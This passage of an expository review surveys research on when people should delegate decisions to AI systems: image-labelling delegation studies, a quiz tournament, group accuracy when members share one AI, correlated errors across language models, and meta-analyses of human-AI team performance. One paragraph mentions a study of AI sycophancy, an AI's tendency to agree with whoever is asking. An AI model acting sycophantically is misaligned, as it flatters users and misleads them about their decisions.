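To delegate a case well, a person has to judge, before seeing the AI's answer, whether they or the AI is more likely to get it right. Fügener and colleagues argue that delegation can outperform the better of the two working alone only if the person and the AI have different strengths and whoever delegates recognises those strengths and acts on them.

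Keeping only the cases you are sure of is a sensible rule, because you lose nothing by handing over a case you would have got wrong, however bad the AI is. But someone with weak metaknowledge, who is poor at judging what they know, may be sure of a wrong answer and keep a case they should have delegated, or doubt a right answer and delegate it.

### Who delegates better?

Fügener and colleagues tested these conditions in two main studies with 902 online workers. Each participant saw 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects and picked a label for each from ten options. Participants earned 5 cents for every correct label, even if the AI had supplied it. The AI, a 2016 image classifier called GoogLeNet Inception v3, labelled 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

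In the first study, one group worked alone. A second group could press a button to delegate any photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. In a third group, the AI delegated photographs to people. It estimated the chance that each of its answers was right. If that estimate was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's answer counted instead.

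| Arrangement | Correct | Difference from the AI alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% | −5.3 |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 0 |
| Person chooses what to delegate | 74.0% | −3.0 |
| AI chooses what to delegate | 87.0% | +10.0 |
| Ceiling (at least one of them right) | 89.9% | +12.9 |

The AI's answers were the same in every arrangement, so a team's score could differ from the AI's 77% only because of the photographs the person decided. When the AI chose which photographs those were, people got ten more right, per hundred in the whole set, than the AI would have. When people chose, they got three fewer right and would have earned more by handing every photograph to the AI.

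People scored 2.3 points higher when they could delegate, but that gain could have been due to chance. By contrast, only three of the 146 people paired with the delegating AI ended up with a lower score than the AI alone.

The ceiling shows that people and the AI had different strengths. The person was right and the AI wrong on about 13 of every 100 photographs, and the reverse was true on about 18. People must therefore have failed either to recognise those photographs or to act on what they recognised.

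### What people knew about their own answers

Participants could tell when a photograph was easy, but couldn't tell hard photographs from nearly hopeless ones. Among the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of unaided people labeled correctly, the share delegated to the AI hardly changed with difficulty. On the fitted trend, it was about 17% for a photograph that one person in ten could label and 19% for one that six in ten could. Among the 59 easier photographs, it fell from about 18% for the hardest to 2% for those that everyone got right.

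To find the reason, the researchers asked 453 participants in the second study to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to keep only photographs rated 4. For a third group, the software enforced this rule by sending every photograph with a lower rating to the AI.

Explaining the rule raised accuracy by 1.9 points, from 74.8% to 76.7%, which could have been chance. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, to 77.5%, which was barely significant. But both groups delegated about 34% of photographs to the AI, up from 13%. People were evidently willing to use the AI once they had a rule, so reluctance doesn't explain why they did no better than the AI alone.

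The ratings show how much people knew about themselves. These figures come from the group that delegated freely, and cover only the photographs they kept:

| Certainty | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

Someone with no metaknowledge would have been right equally often at every level of certainty. These participants were right twice as often when they were certain as when they were most unsure, so they knew a good deal about which of their answers to trust. But 13% of the answers they were certain of were wrong, and people following the rule would never send those photographs to the AI. They would also hand over many photographs that they could label correctly despite their doubts.

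The score under the enforced rule was only half a point above the AI's own score, so even on the photographs people were certain about, they did barely better than the AI would have. They seem to have been certain mostly about photographs that were easy for both them and the AI.

People with perfect metaknowledge could have reached the ceiling by delegating only the photographs they would get wrong. Those with imperfect metaknowledge also need to know what the AI is good at, because their own certainty isn't enough to decide which cases to delegate. Someone with a 70% chance of being right should keep a case if the AI has a 50% chance and delegate it if the AI has a 90% chance.

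Practice with feedback didn't help. In a later study with 289 people, half the participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. They delegated 12.4% of photographs, those who got no feedback delegated 12.0%, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups got barely more than half their final answers correct, much worse than participants in the earlier studies. They had more reason to delegate than the earlier participants, but did so about as rarely.

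### How fair is the comparison with the AI?

The experiment only simulated delegation by the AI. The people in that group labelled all 100 photographs without any AI, and the researchers then calculated what the score would have been if the AI had passed on the ones it was unsure about. This calculation assumes that people work just as well when they know a machine has sent them a case. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) point out that research on AI delegation generally makes this assumption, although people might behave differently in a real team.

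Hemmer and colleagues also tested people who received cases from an AI. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that this delegation improved performance and satisfaction whether or not people knew the AI was delegating to them. That makes the simulated result more believable, though it doesn't confirm the 87%.

The researchers took the threshold from people who had labelled the same photographs, which is another advantage that a real system might not have. The threshold didn't need to be exact, however, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 would have given an accuracy above 84%.

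A more serious limitation is that this AI was unusually good at judging its own answers. It had been trained on the same image database the photographs came from. Its scores implied that it would classify 76.9% of the photographs correctly, almost exactly what it achieved. To make the task harder, the researchers lowered the resolution of the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. People alone were right 48% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, simulated delegation by the AI still raised accuracy to about 63%.

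An AI with less reliable confidence would delegate less well. Reliable confidence can also matter when an AI gives advice. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all 110 participants had an AI that was right 66% of the time, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in some groups than in others. Participants' final answers were 67% correct when the AI's confidence was uninformative and 78% correct when it was almost perfectly informative.

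Even an AI whose confidence is reliable in ordinary cases can fail to hand over a case when a person has information it lacks. In the image task, the AI and the person had the same photograph, so a low confidence score was a useful sign that a person should look. But Meehl's formula would still give a high probability that the man with the broken leg was going to the cinema, so the case would not be passed to a person, and only the observer could recognise that it should be. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting an AI delegate when both have the same evidence, but much weaker evidence for doing so when the person knows a fact that the AI lacks.

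### Delegation in a quiz tournament

Skilled people working with newer AI systems make fewer mistakes, at least when they can see the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor and colleagues studied 24 quiz matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents that used language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The matches included both delegation and advice, so the researchers could compare them.

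In one part of each match, a moderator read clues that became gradually easier, and any player or AI could interrupt to answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and could not answer that question again. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation, because the AI could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer.

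Gor and colleagues recorded 387 of these delegation decisions. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which gained 79% of the points possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a team that knows nothing about an AI has to see it make mistakes before having a reason to mute it. Muting also applied to every topic, so a team that muted an AI because it was bad at music lost its help with military history too. Even players who knew exactly where the AI was weak couldn't delegate question by question.

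In the other part of the match, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their explanations and confidence, and then made a final decision. Over 1,440 decisions, the team's first answer was right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI 59.4%, and the team's final answer 81.7%. Picking the right AI answer whenever either AI was correct would have scored only 77.6%.

Teams switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, or about ten times in the whole tournament. The AI's advice therefore rarely displaced what these experts knew. Teams also missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one.

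Seeing the answer probably made the quiz players' decision easier. A player who can't remember a name may recognise it when someone suggests it, whereas a person who delegates has to predict whether an unseen answer will be right. But the quiz players were also experts who could discuss each answer with teammates, which may also explain why their results differed from those of the image experiments.

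The AI's answers could also reinforce a mistake. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of the cases where they could have. When players said they had relied on the AIs' stated confidence in such disagreements, they were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they had relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

The quiz teams got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. In the image study, by contrast, feedback made no difference. The quiz teams could learn which AI to trust and on what subjects, which may be easier than learning which of one's own answers are wrong. The quiz study was observational, so it can't show what caused the improvement.

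### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

If good delegation depends on comparing a person's chance of being right with the AI's, people should need information about both. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* with 240 people who had to decide whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw the age, education, occupation and working hours of 12 people, and chose which cases to delegate to the AI before classifying any.

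One group could look up how income varied with each of these features, for example, what share of people in an occupation earned more than $50,000. Another could look up how the AI's accuracy varied with each feature. A third could look up both, and a comparison group had neither.

| Information available | Team accuracy compared with no information, in points |
|---|---|
| About incomes | +1.7 |
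| About the AI's accuracy | +2.5 |
| Both | +7.2 |

Only the gain from having both kinds of information was statistically significant. Using the AI more doesn't fully explain it. Participants with both delegated only about 0.7 more of their 12 cases than those with neither, and that difference could have been chance. Even if the AI was 30 percentage points more accurate than they were, delegating those extra cases at random would have added less than two points. They must have become better at choosing which cases to delegate, at classifying the ones they kept, or both.

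This suggests that people don't have to be poor at delegating. But the people in this study had detailed figures on where the AI was accurate. In many workplaces nobody has measured this, and figures broken down by recorded features would not cover a private fact that no one had recorded.

People can also know that the AI is better at a task and still not delegate it. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two invented crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind speed. Participants got a useful hint about one crop, which made it easier to predict than the other. They saw the AI's record on each crop before deciding which predictions to delegate.

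Erlei and colleagues wanted to know whether people judged the AI separately on each crop. They compared groups in which the AI was equally good at the easy crop but either good or bad at the hard one. Its performance on the hard crop should not have affected whether people delegated the easy one, but it did:

| Random variation in water needs | Easy crop delegated, AI good at both | Easy crop delegated, AI bad at the hard crop |
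|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Large but rare | 52% | 41% |

In all four groups, the AI's average error on the easy crop was about a third of the participants' own or less, so nearly everyone should have delegated that crop. When the random variation was large but rare, the AI's failures on the hard crop didn't significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easy one, but people delegated the easy one less.

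The effect didn't always go the same way. In one comparison, the AI's mistakes on the easy crop made people delegate the hard one more often, 82% of the time instead of 71%, which the researchers hadn't expected. People apparently carry impressions of an AI from one task to another, but how they do so is hard to predict. For example, a shop's buyer who has seen a system forecast coat sales badly might stop using it for umbrellas, even if it forecasts those very well.

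### Does crowding out cause mis-delegation?

The image experiments show that mis-delegation can happen without crowding out, which Chen and colleagues named as a cause when they introduced their hiring experiment. In the two main image studies, participants never saw the AI's answers, so no recommendation could have displaced what they knew. They also didn't trust the AI too much in general, since they delegated only about 13% of photographs when left to themselves, while people working alone got 28% wrong.

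Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) attribute the poor delegation to weak metaknowledge in the published version of their paper, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. That explanation fits the results, but people's certainty was more informative than a phrase like "not able to assess their own capabilities" suggests.

Crowding out might still make mis-delegation worse. If seeing the AI's answers makes people worse at telling which of their own answers are right, they will probably delegate less well afterwards. Several experiments have tested the first part of this argument by measuring how AI advice affects people's confidence.

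Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, analysed 458 people who labelled 100 photographs and rated their certainty from 1 to 4. At random, some worked alone, some saw the AI's suggestion, and some saw both its suggestion and how certain it was. The regression results give these average ratings:

| Help from the AI | Certainty when wrong | Certainty when right | Gap |
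|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
| Suggestion | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| Suggestion and its certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

AI suggestions made people more certain of all their answers, but especially of the wrong ones, so their certainty became a poorer guide to whether they were right. When people were also shown how certain the AI was, their own certainty became a better guide than it had been without suggestions.

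Some of the change may have arisen because the AI helped people correctly label photographs they still found doubtful, which would lower their average certainty when right. When Taudien and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the photographs, the extra certainty about wrong answers shrank by about half. Because people rated their certainty about final answers they gave with the AI's help, the ratings don't show whether they had become worse at judging what they knew unaided.

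In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 participants made 40 predictions about people's incomes alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. Participants averaged 64% correct without the AI's help. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported about 80% confidence on average. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's level while they worked with it and remained closer to that level afterwards. Immediate feedback on whether answers were correct weakened the effect.

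Before working with the AI, the more accurate participants tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. A fall of this size among 270 people could be chance, and there was no comparison group that worked without the AI. The correlation also measures whether more accurate participants were more confident than less accurate ones. Delegating well requires a different ability, since people need to know which of their *own* answers are likely to be right.

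One arrangement in the same experiment came close to delegation, giving the final decision to either the person or the AI, depending on which reported more confidence. Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly lost more correct answers, both their own and the AI's. But Li and colleagues didn't manipulate this match, so participants who were worse at the task might have had both poorly matched confidence and lower team scores.

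The change in confidence may even lead people to keep too many cases, whereas the usual worry about crowding out is that they give up cases they understand. Most of Li and colleagues' participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made them more overconfident. When the AI only gave advice, participants with poorly matched confidence rejected more of its correct answers and accepted fewer of its wrong ones. People who treat advice this way would probably also hand over too few cases.

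Advice on open-ended work can raise people's confidence too. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a work retreat. In one study, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without AI advice, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. In the first study, they removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

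These experiments show that AI advice can change how confident people are, sometimes in ways that would make them delegate badly. But none of the experiments gave people advice and then measured which cases they chose to hand over, so we cannot conclude from them that crowding out causes mis-delegation.

The image study with feedback comes closer. Participants who saw the AI's answer after every photograph delegated about as often as those who never saw its answers, and were about as accurate. If seeing an AI's answers were enough to damage delegation, some sign of it might have appeared over 100 photographs. But these participants saw the AI's answer only after they had answered or delegated, and they saw the correct answer at the same time. Seeing the AI's answer first, and never learning the correct one, could have a different effect.

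## What does a group lose when its members consult the same AI?

An AI can make every member of a group more accurate and still make the group less accurate. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If they vote, the majority is right about 84% of the time, because the others usually outvote anyone who makes a mistake. If all five instead follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes 10 percentage points more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls to 80% because the vote is just the AI's answer counted five times.

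People rarely follow an AI every time. The table shows what happens if each of the five independently copies it on a random share of questions, and its errors are unrelated to theirs:

| Share of answers copied from the AI | Each person right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| 25% | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A little copying from the AI helps the group, because the AI's answer then works much like an extra vote. With more copying, the group gets worse even though each member keeps improving, so people who check only their own results have no reason to stop.

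The AI's answer is still worth having. If the five vote before seeing it and then count it once, as about 1.6 votes, it settles every 3–2 split and loses to larger majorities. The group is then right 88% of the time. (The weight comes from the logarithm of each voter's odds of being right.)

### The Borgs study

Fügener and colleagues examined this loss in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. The Borgs of the title are cyborgs who perform well individually but have no individuality. In an image task, a person shows what the paper calls unique human knowledge by correctly labeling photographs that the AI gets wrong. Both see the same picture, so this knowledge isn't limited to private facts.

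As in Taudien and colleagues' study of confidence, 458 online workers labelled photographs alone, with a suggestion from the AI used in the delegation experiments, or with that suggestion plus the AI's certainty. With the AI's help, individual workers became more accurate, but their answers became more alike and their unique human knowledge fell.

Some of that convergence is harmless, because people who become more accurate agree more often on the right answers, but it does harm when they agree on the AI's mistakes.

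The researchers observed individual answers but simulated the groups. From the simulation, they concluded that groups with AI help are far less effective than groups without it. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, later reused the data to estimate how often groups of one to ten people would be right. The figures below come from straight lines that Fügener, Walzner and Gupta fitted to those results, so they are approximate:

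| | Average photograph | AI 40% likely to be right | AI 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 68% | 56% | 73% |
| One person with AI | 81% | 54% | 94% |
| Ten people without AI | 87% | 81% | 89% |
| Ten people with AI | 84% | 53% | 99% |

On the average photograph, the loss from 87% to 84% is modest, and groups of up to about six people did better with the AI. But the benefit of having a group nearly disappears. Without the AI, ten people do 19 points better than one, but with it they do only three points better.

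Most of the loss in accuracy comes from photographs that are hard for the AI. On these, seeing the recommendation lowers a single person's accuracy by about two points and the accuracy of a group of ten by 28. People working alone make different mistakes on these photographs, so the group can still find the right label. When they all see the same wrong recommendation, many of them make the same mistake. An employer who tested the AI only on individual workers would hardly notice the problem.

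Showing people how certain the AI was brought groups of ten back to about 87% on average, but only to 62% on the photographs that were hard for the AI. It made people less likely to accept wrong advice but also slightly less likely to accept correct advice.

Simulating a vote from real answers is reasonable, since voters don't need to meet, but a simulated vote can't show what happens when people discuss a case. Discussion is necessary when only one member knows the decisive fact. If one of ten observers knows that Meehl's man has broken his leg, the other nine will outvote that observer however independently they think.

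### Personalised advice and other corrections

Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the AI's advice, and report that such measures work well for both individuals and groups. One way to personalise advice is to withhold some of it. In *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022) show that larger groups should get less advice, because the harm from wrong advice grows relative to the benefit of correct advice as a group gets larger.

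The reason is easiest to see if people always follow the advice they receive. A person who is right 70% of the time benefits from advice that is right more than 70% of the time. A majority vote of five such people is right 84% of the time without advice, so the advice has to be right more often than that to help them. For 25 people, it has to be right more than 98% of the time.

Walzner and colleagues also tested a system that took group size into account when deciding what advice to give. In an image classification experiment, it reduced the harm from wrong advice and raised the group's accuracy. But like an AI that delegates, such a system can be confidently wrong because it lacks a private fact, and it then still gives its advice to people who might have known the right answer.

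For numerical forecasts, a manager can let everyone see the AI's answer and correct the average afterwards. Suppose ten buyers expect to sell 100 coats on average, and the AI forecasts 200. Each buyer thinks the AI is about as accurate as they are and moves halfway toward its forecast, which is sensible for one person. But the group's average is now 150, so the AI counts for as much as all ten buyers together. If the ten original forecasts and the AI's are equally precise and have unrelated errors, the best estimate is about 109.

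*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, an INSEAD working paper, proposes a correction that moves the average of people's final forecasts towards or away from the average of their first forecasts. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI, the unassisted group and the assisted group, and often more accurate. The method works only if people record a forecast before they see the AI's.

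### Would using different AIs help?

If the trouble is that everyone consults one AI, giving people different ones might seem to solve it. How much this helps depends on how often the AIs make the same mistakes. A formula for the variance of an average, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to groups of AIs, gives the number of independent voters that N correlated voters are worth:

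effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one voter being right and another being right. In the example where five people each copy half their answers from the AI, ρ is 0.21, so the five are equivalent to about 2.7 independent voters.

Current AIs can be much more alike than that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied stock calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found a correlation of 0.96. Together, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

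Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. When something unexpected happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, even if they share no bias.

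*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. Switching to a more accurate AI from another company may therefore restore less independence than it seems to.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge, even though sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with whoever is asking, should push people with different views further apart. The convergence was stronger in tasks where the AI offered relatively more opposing arguments. The paper attributes part of the convergence to information in the advice, so some of these people may have been converging on better choices.

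### Groups that share an AI and talk

An AI that guides a discussion without recommending an answer gives the members nothing to copy. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of AI in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 groups of three people, who used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Each member's ratings favored a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by combining its members' ratings.

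In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against an early consensus. It did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best candidate. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member.

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
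| Private ratings of the best candidate mentioned, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both versions raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. Better sharing of private knowledge can explain only part of this increase. Only the messages to the group significantly increased how many private ratings people mentioned, and even those groups left out most private ratings.

The scoring also rewarded agreement, since a group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. Some groups without it may have failed because only two members chose the best candidate. The experiment is good evidence that a shared AI need not damage a group's decision, but Córdova and colleagues did not compare this AI with one that recommended a candidate.

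### Advertisements made with one AI

Sharing an AI can also make a group's creative work less varied. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had, but nearly everyone paired with the AI guessed correctly.

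People working with the AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker in 40 minutes than people working in human pairs. Raters thought their text was better and their images slightly worse. Human pairs still produced more per team, and they may have been slower per worker partly because both members had to confirm each advertisement. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added to what one person could do.

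Ju and Aral's figure of 17% more delegation comes from comparing the AI's share of the text editing, 58%, with a human partner's share, 50%. The human share is 50% by definition, because the two members' shares in a human pair must average one half.

The advertisements made with the AI were more alike in wording. People who delegated more to it produced better text but less varied advertisements. Since people chose how much to delegate, this doesn't prove that delegating caused either result.

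Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads made with the AI did about as well overall as those made by human pairs on cost per click, the share of viewers who clicked and how long people read the report. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks and longer reading times. Better images seemed to make clicks cheaper, but the effect was not statistically significant.

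The market test compared the advertisements on average, so it may have missed the main harm of similarity. An advertiser who tries many versions and keeps the best one benefits from a varied pool, even if the average version is no better. The AI also probably displaced little private knowledge here, since the participants had no prior connection to the think tank.

### When diversity is worth little

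The opening example depends heavily on the five people making unrelated errors. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. Under the model of correlated voters in *Unanimously Bullish*, the five people's majority would be right about 79% of the time if their answers had a correlation of 0.1, and about 76% of the time at 0.2. Either way, following the AI, which is right 80% of the time, would help both the individuals and the group. People who share training, sources and habits may have little independence to lose by consulting the same AI.

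Independence also matters less when the AI is much more accurate. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, five independent people could raise accuracy only to 95.6%, by overruling it when all five disagree with it. With the AI that was right 80% of the time, counting everyone's vote properly raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

A shared AI may not influence expert groups much. Spiro looked for an effect on Metaculus, a forecasting site, by comparing the community's forecasts on 179 questions just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but no more than expected from forecasts becoming more accurate. The test was too weak to rule out an effect, and it covered a period when few forecasters would have relied on a chatbot.

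Many people who use the same AI never pool their answers. If five recruiters each fill a different job, the employer gains whenever a recruiter becomes more accurate. But shared errors can still matter. If five hospitals face the same unfamiliar disease and all follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that they all get it wrong. If each hospital relied on its own judgement and was right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, the chance would be about 0.2%, and the hospitals that were right could alert the others.

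## Is deferring too much the main reason human-AI teams underperform?

The evidence so far shows people deferring to AI both too much and too little. The hiring participants lost some of what they knew after reading the AI's reasoning, and groups that shared an AI repeated its mistakes. But the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by accepting all its recommendations, and the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Knowing how far teams fall short, and where, helps show which error does more damage.

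### How large is the shortfall?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

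The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, teams did slightly better than either party alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results.

The shortfall reappears in an update that covers only generative AI, though earlier results had given some reason to think it was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. For the update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better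 alone (g = −0.35).

The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It is −0.20 without eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers. The shortfall with generative AI is therefore probably about as large as it was with older systems.

### Where the losses occur

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. A team that did worse than its AI could have matched it by accepting every recommendation, so the person must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the team did worse than the person would have alone, ignoring the AI would have prevented the loss.

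The losses were concentrated in experiments where the AI was better than people, in which teams fell well below the AI (g = −0.54). Where people were better, teams beat both people and AI working alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

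Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The pattern could also arise if everyone were equally good at judging the AI but too attached to their own answers.

Suppose a reluctant person switches to the AI's answer in 50% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, while a more willing person switches in 80% and 50%, respectively. Both are 30 percentage points more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

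| Right decisions in 100 disagreements | AI right in 70, person in 30 | AI right in 30, person in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Better party alone | 70 | 70 |
| Reluctant person with the AI | 59 | 71 |
| Willing person with the AI | 71 | 59 |

The reluctant person loses a lot when the AI is better and gains a little when it is worse. The willing person has the opposite results. In the experiments, the losses appeared where the AI was better than people, so the participants behaved more like the reluctant person. If most of them had deferred too much, the losses should have appeared where people were better.

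This argument is weaker for generative AI. In the 2026 update, teams did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger than the people, but not when the people were stronger. People who are reluctant to defer should still gain from working with a weaker AI, but that gain did not clearly reappear, possibly because people follow a chatbot more readily than an older classifier. Both analyses also compare different experiments, so the tasks and participants varied along with the AI's relative skill.

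The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to follow the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

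Results were somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out whether the AI was right. But none of these studies varied feedback experimentally. The image study did, and feedback made no difference to how well people delegated. If Berger and colleagues are right, much of the shortfall comes from people not knowing which answers to accept, and trusting the AI more or less overall wouldn't fix that.

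### Eight ways a case can turn out

An average shortfall can't show which mistakes produced it. For that, researchers need to know whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. This gives eight combinations, which Campagner and colleagues call reliance patterns. They counted them in seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision:

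| Radiologist's first judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions on these counts. Human correction is met when people who keep their own answer against the AI's are right more often than wrong. The radiologists failed this condition, because they held out against a wrong AI 202 times and against a right one 238 times. Algorithmic correction is met when switching to the AI's answer helps more often than it hurts. The radiologists met this condition, with 46 good switches and 21 bad ones.

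Their main theorem links these conditions to complementarity. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the team beats both parties when both conditions hold, and only then. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Cases where the AI and the final decision are both right, or both wrong, cancel out of the comparison between them, which leaves

team − AI = wrong AI answers corrected − right AI answers rejected

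That difference is positive exactly when human correction holds. The comparison with the person works the same way:

team − person = person's errors corrected − person's right answers dropped

When the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI also beats the person, so human correction alone is enough for the team to outperform both.

Real clinicians do sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. The knee radiologists changed 11 such answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, a net loss of ten. The general version of the theorem requires each of the two differences above to be larger than this net loss. In the knee study, the team gave 46 fewer right answers than the AI. The failure of human correction accounted for 36 of these, and changes to answers the AI agreed with accounted for the other ten.

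### What the clinicians did

The percentages and differences below come from the same published counts. They compare how often clinicians dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer with how often they started out wrong and rejected a correct AI answer.

| Study | AI's lead over clinicians, in points | Correct judgements dropped | Correct AI answers rejected | Team compared with the better party, in points |
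|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | +3.9 | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) | −3.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | +10.7 | 12 of 83 (14%) | 102 of 173 (59%) | −3.6 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | +10.5 | 75 of 485 (15%) | 649 of 1,025 (63%) | −5.6 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | +3.1 | 61 of 397 (15%) | 350 of 534 (66%) | −0.5 |
| Spine X-rays | −1.0 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | +9.4 |
| Ulcerative colitis | −2.7 | 141 of 635 (22%) | 345 of 519 (66%) | +1.6 |
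| Colorectal lesions | −3.9 | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 251 of 1,078 (23%) | +3.4 |

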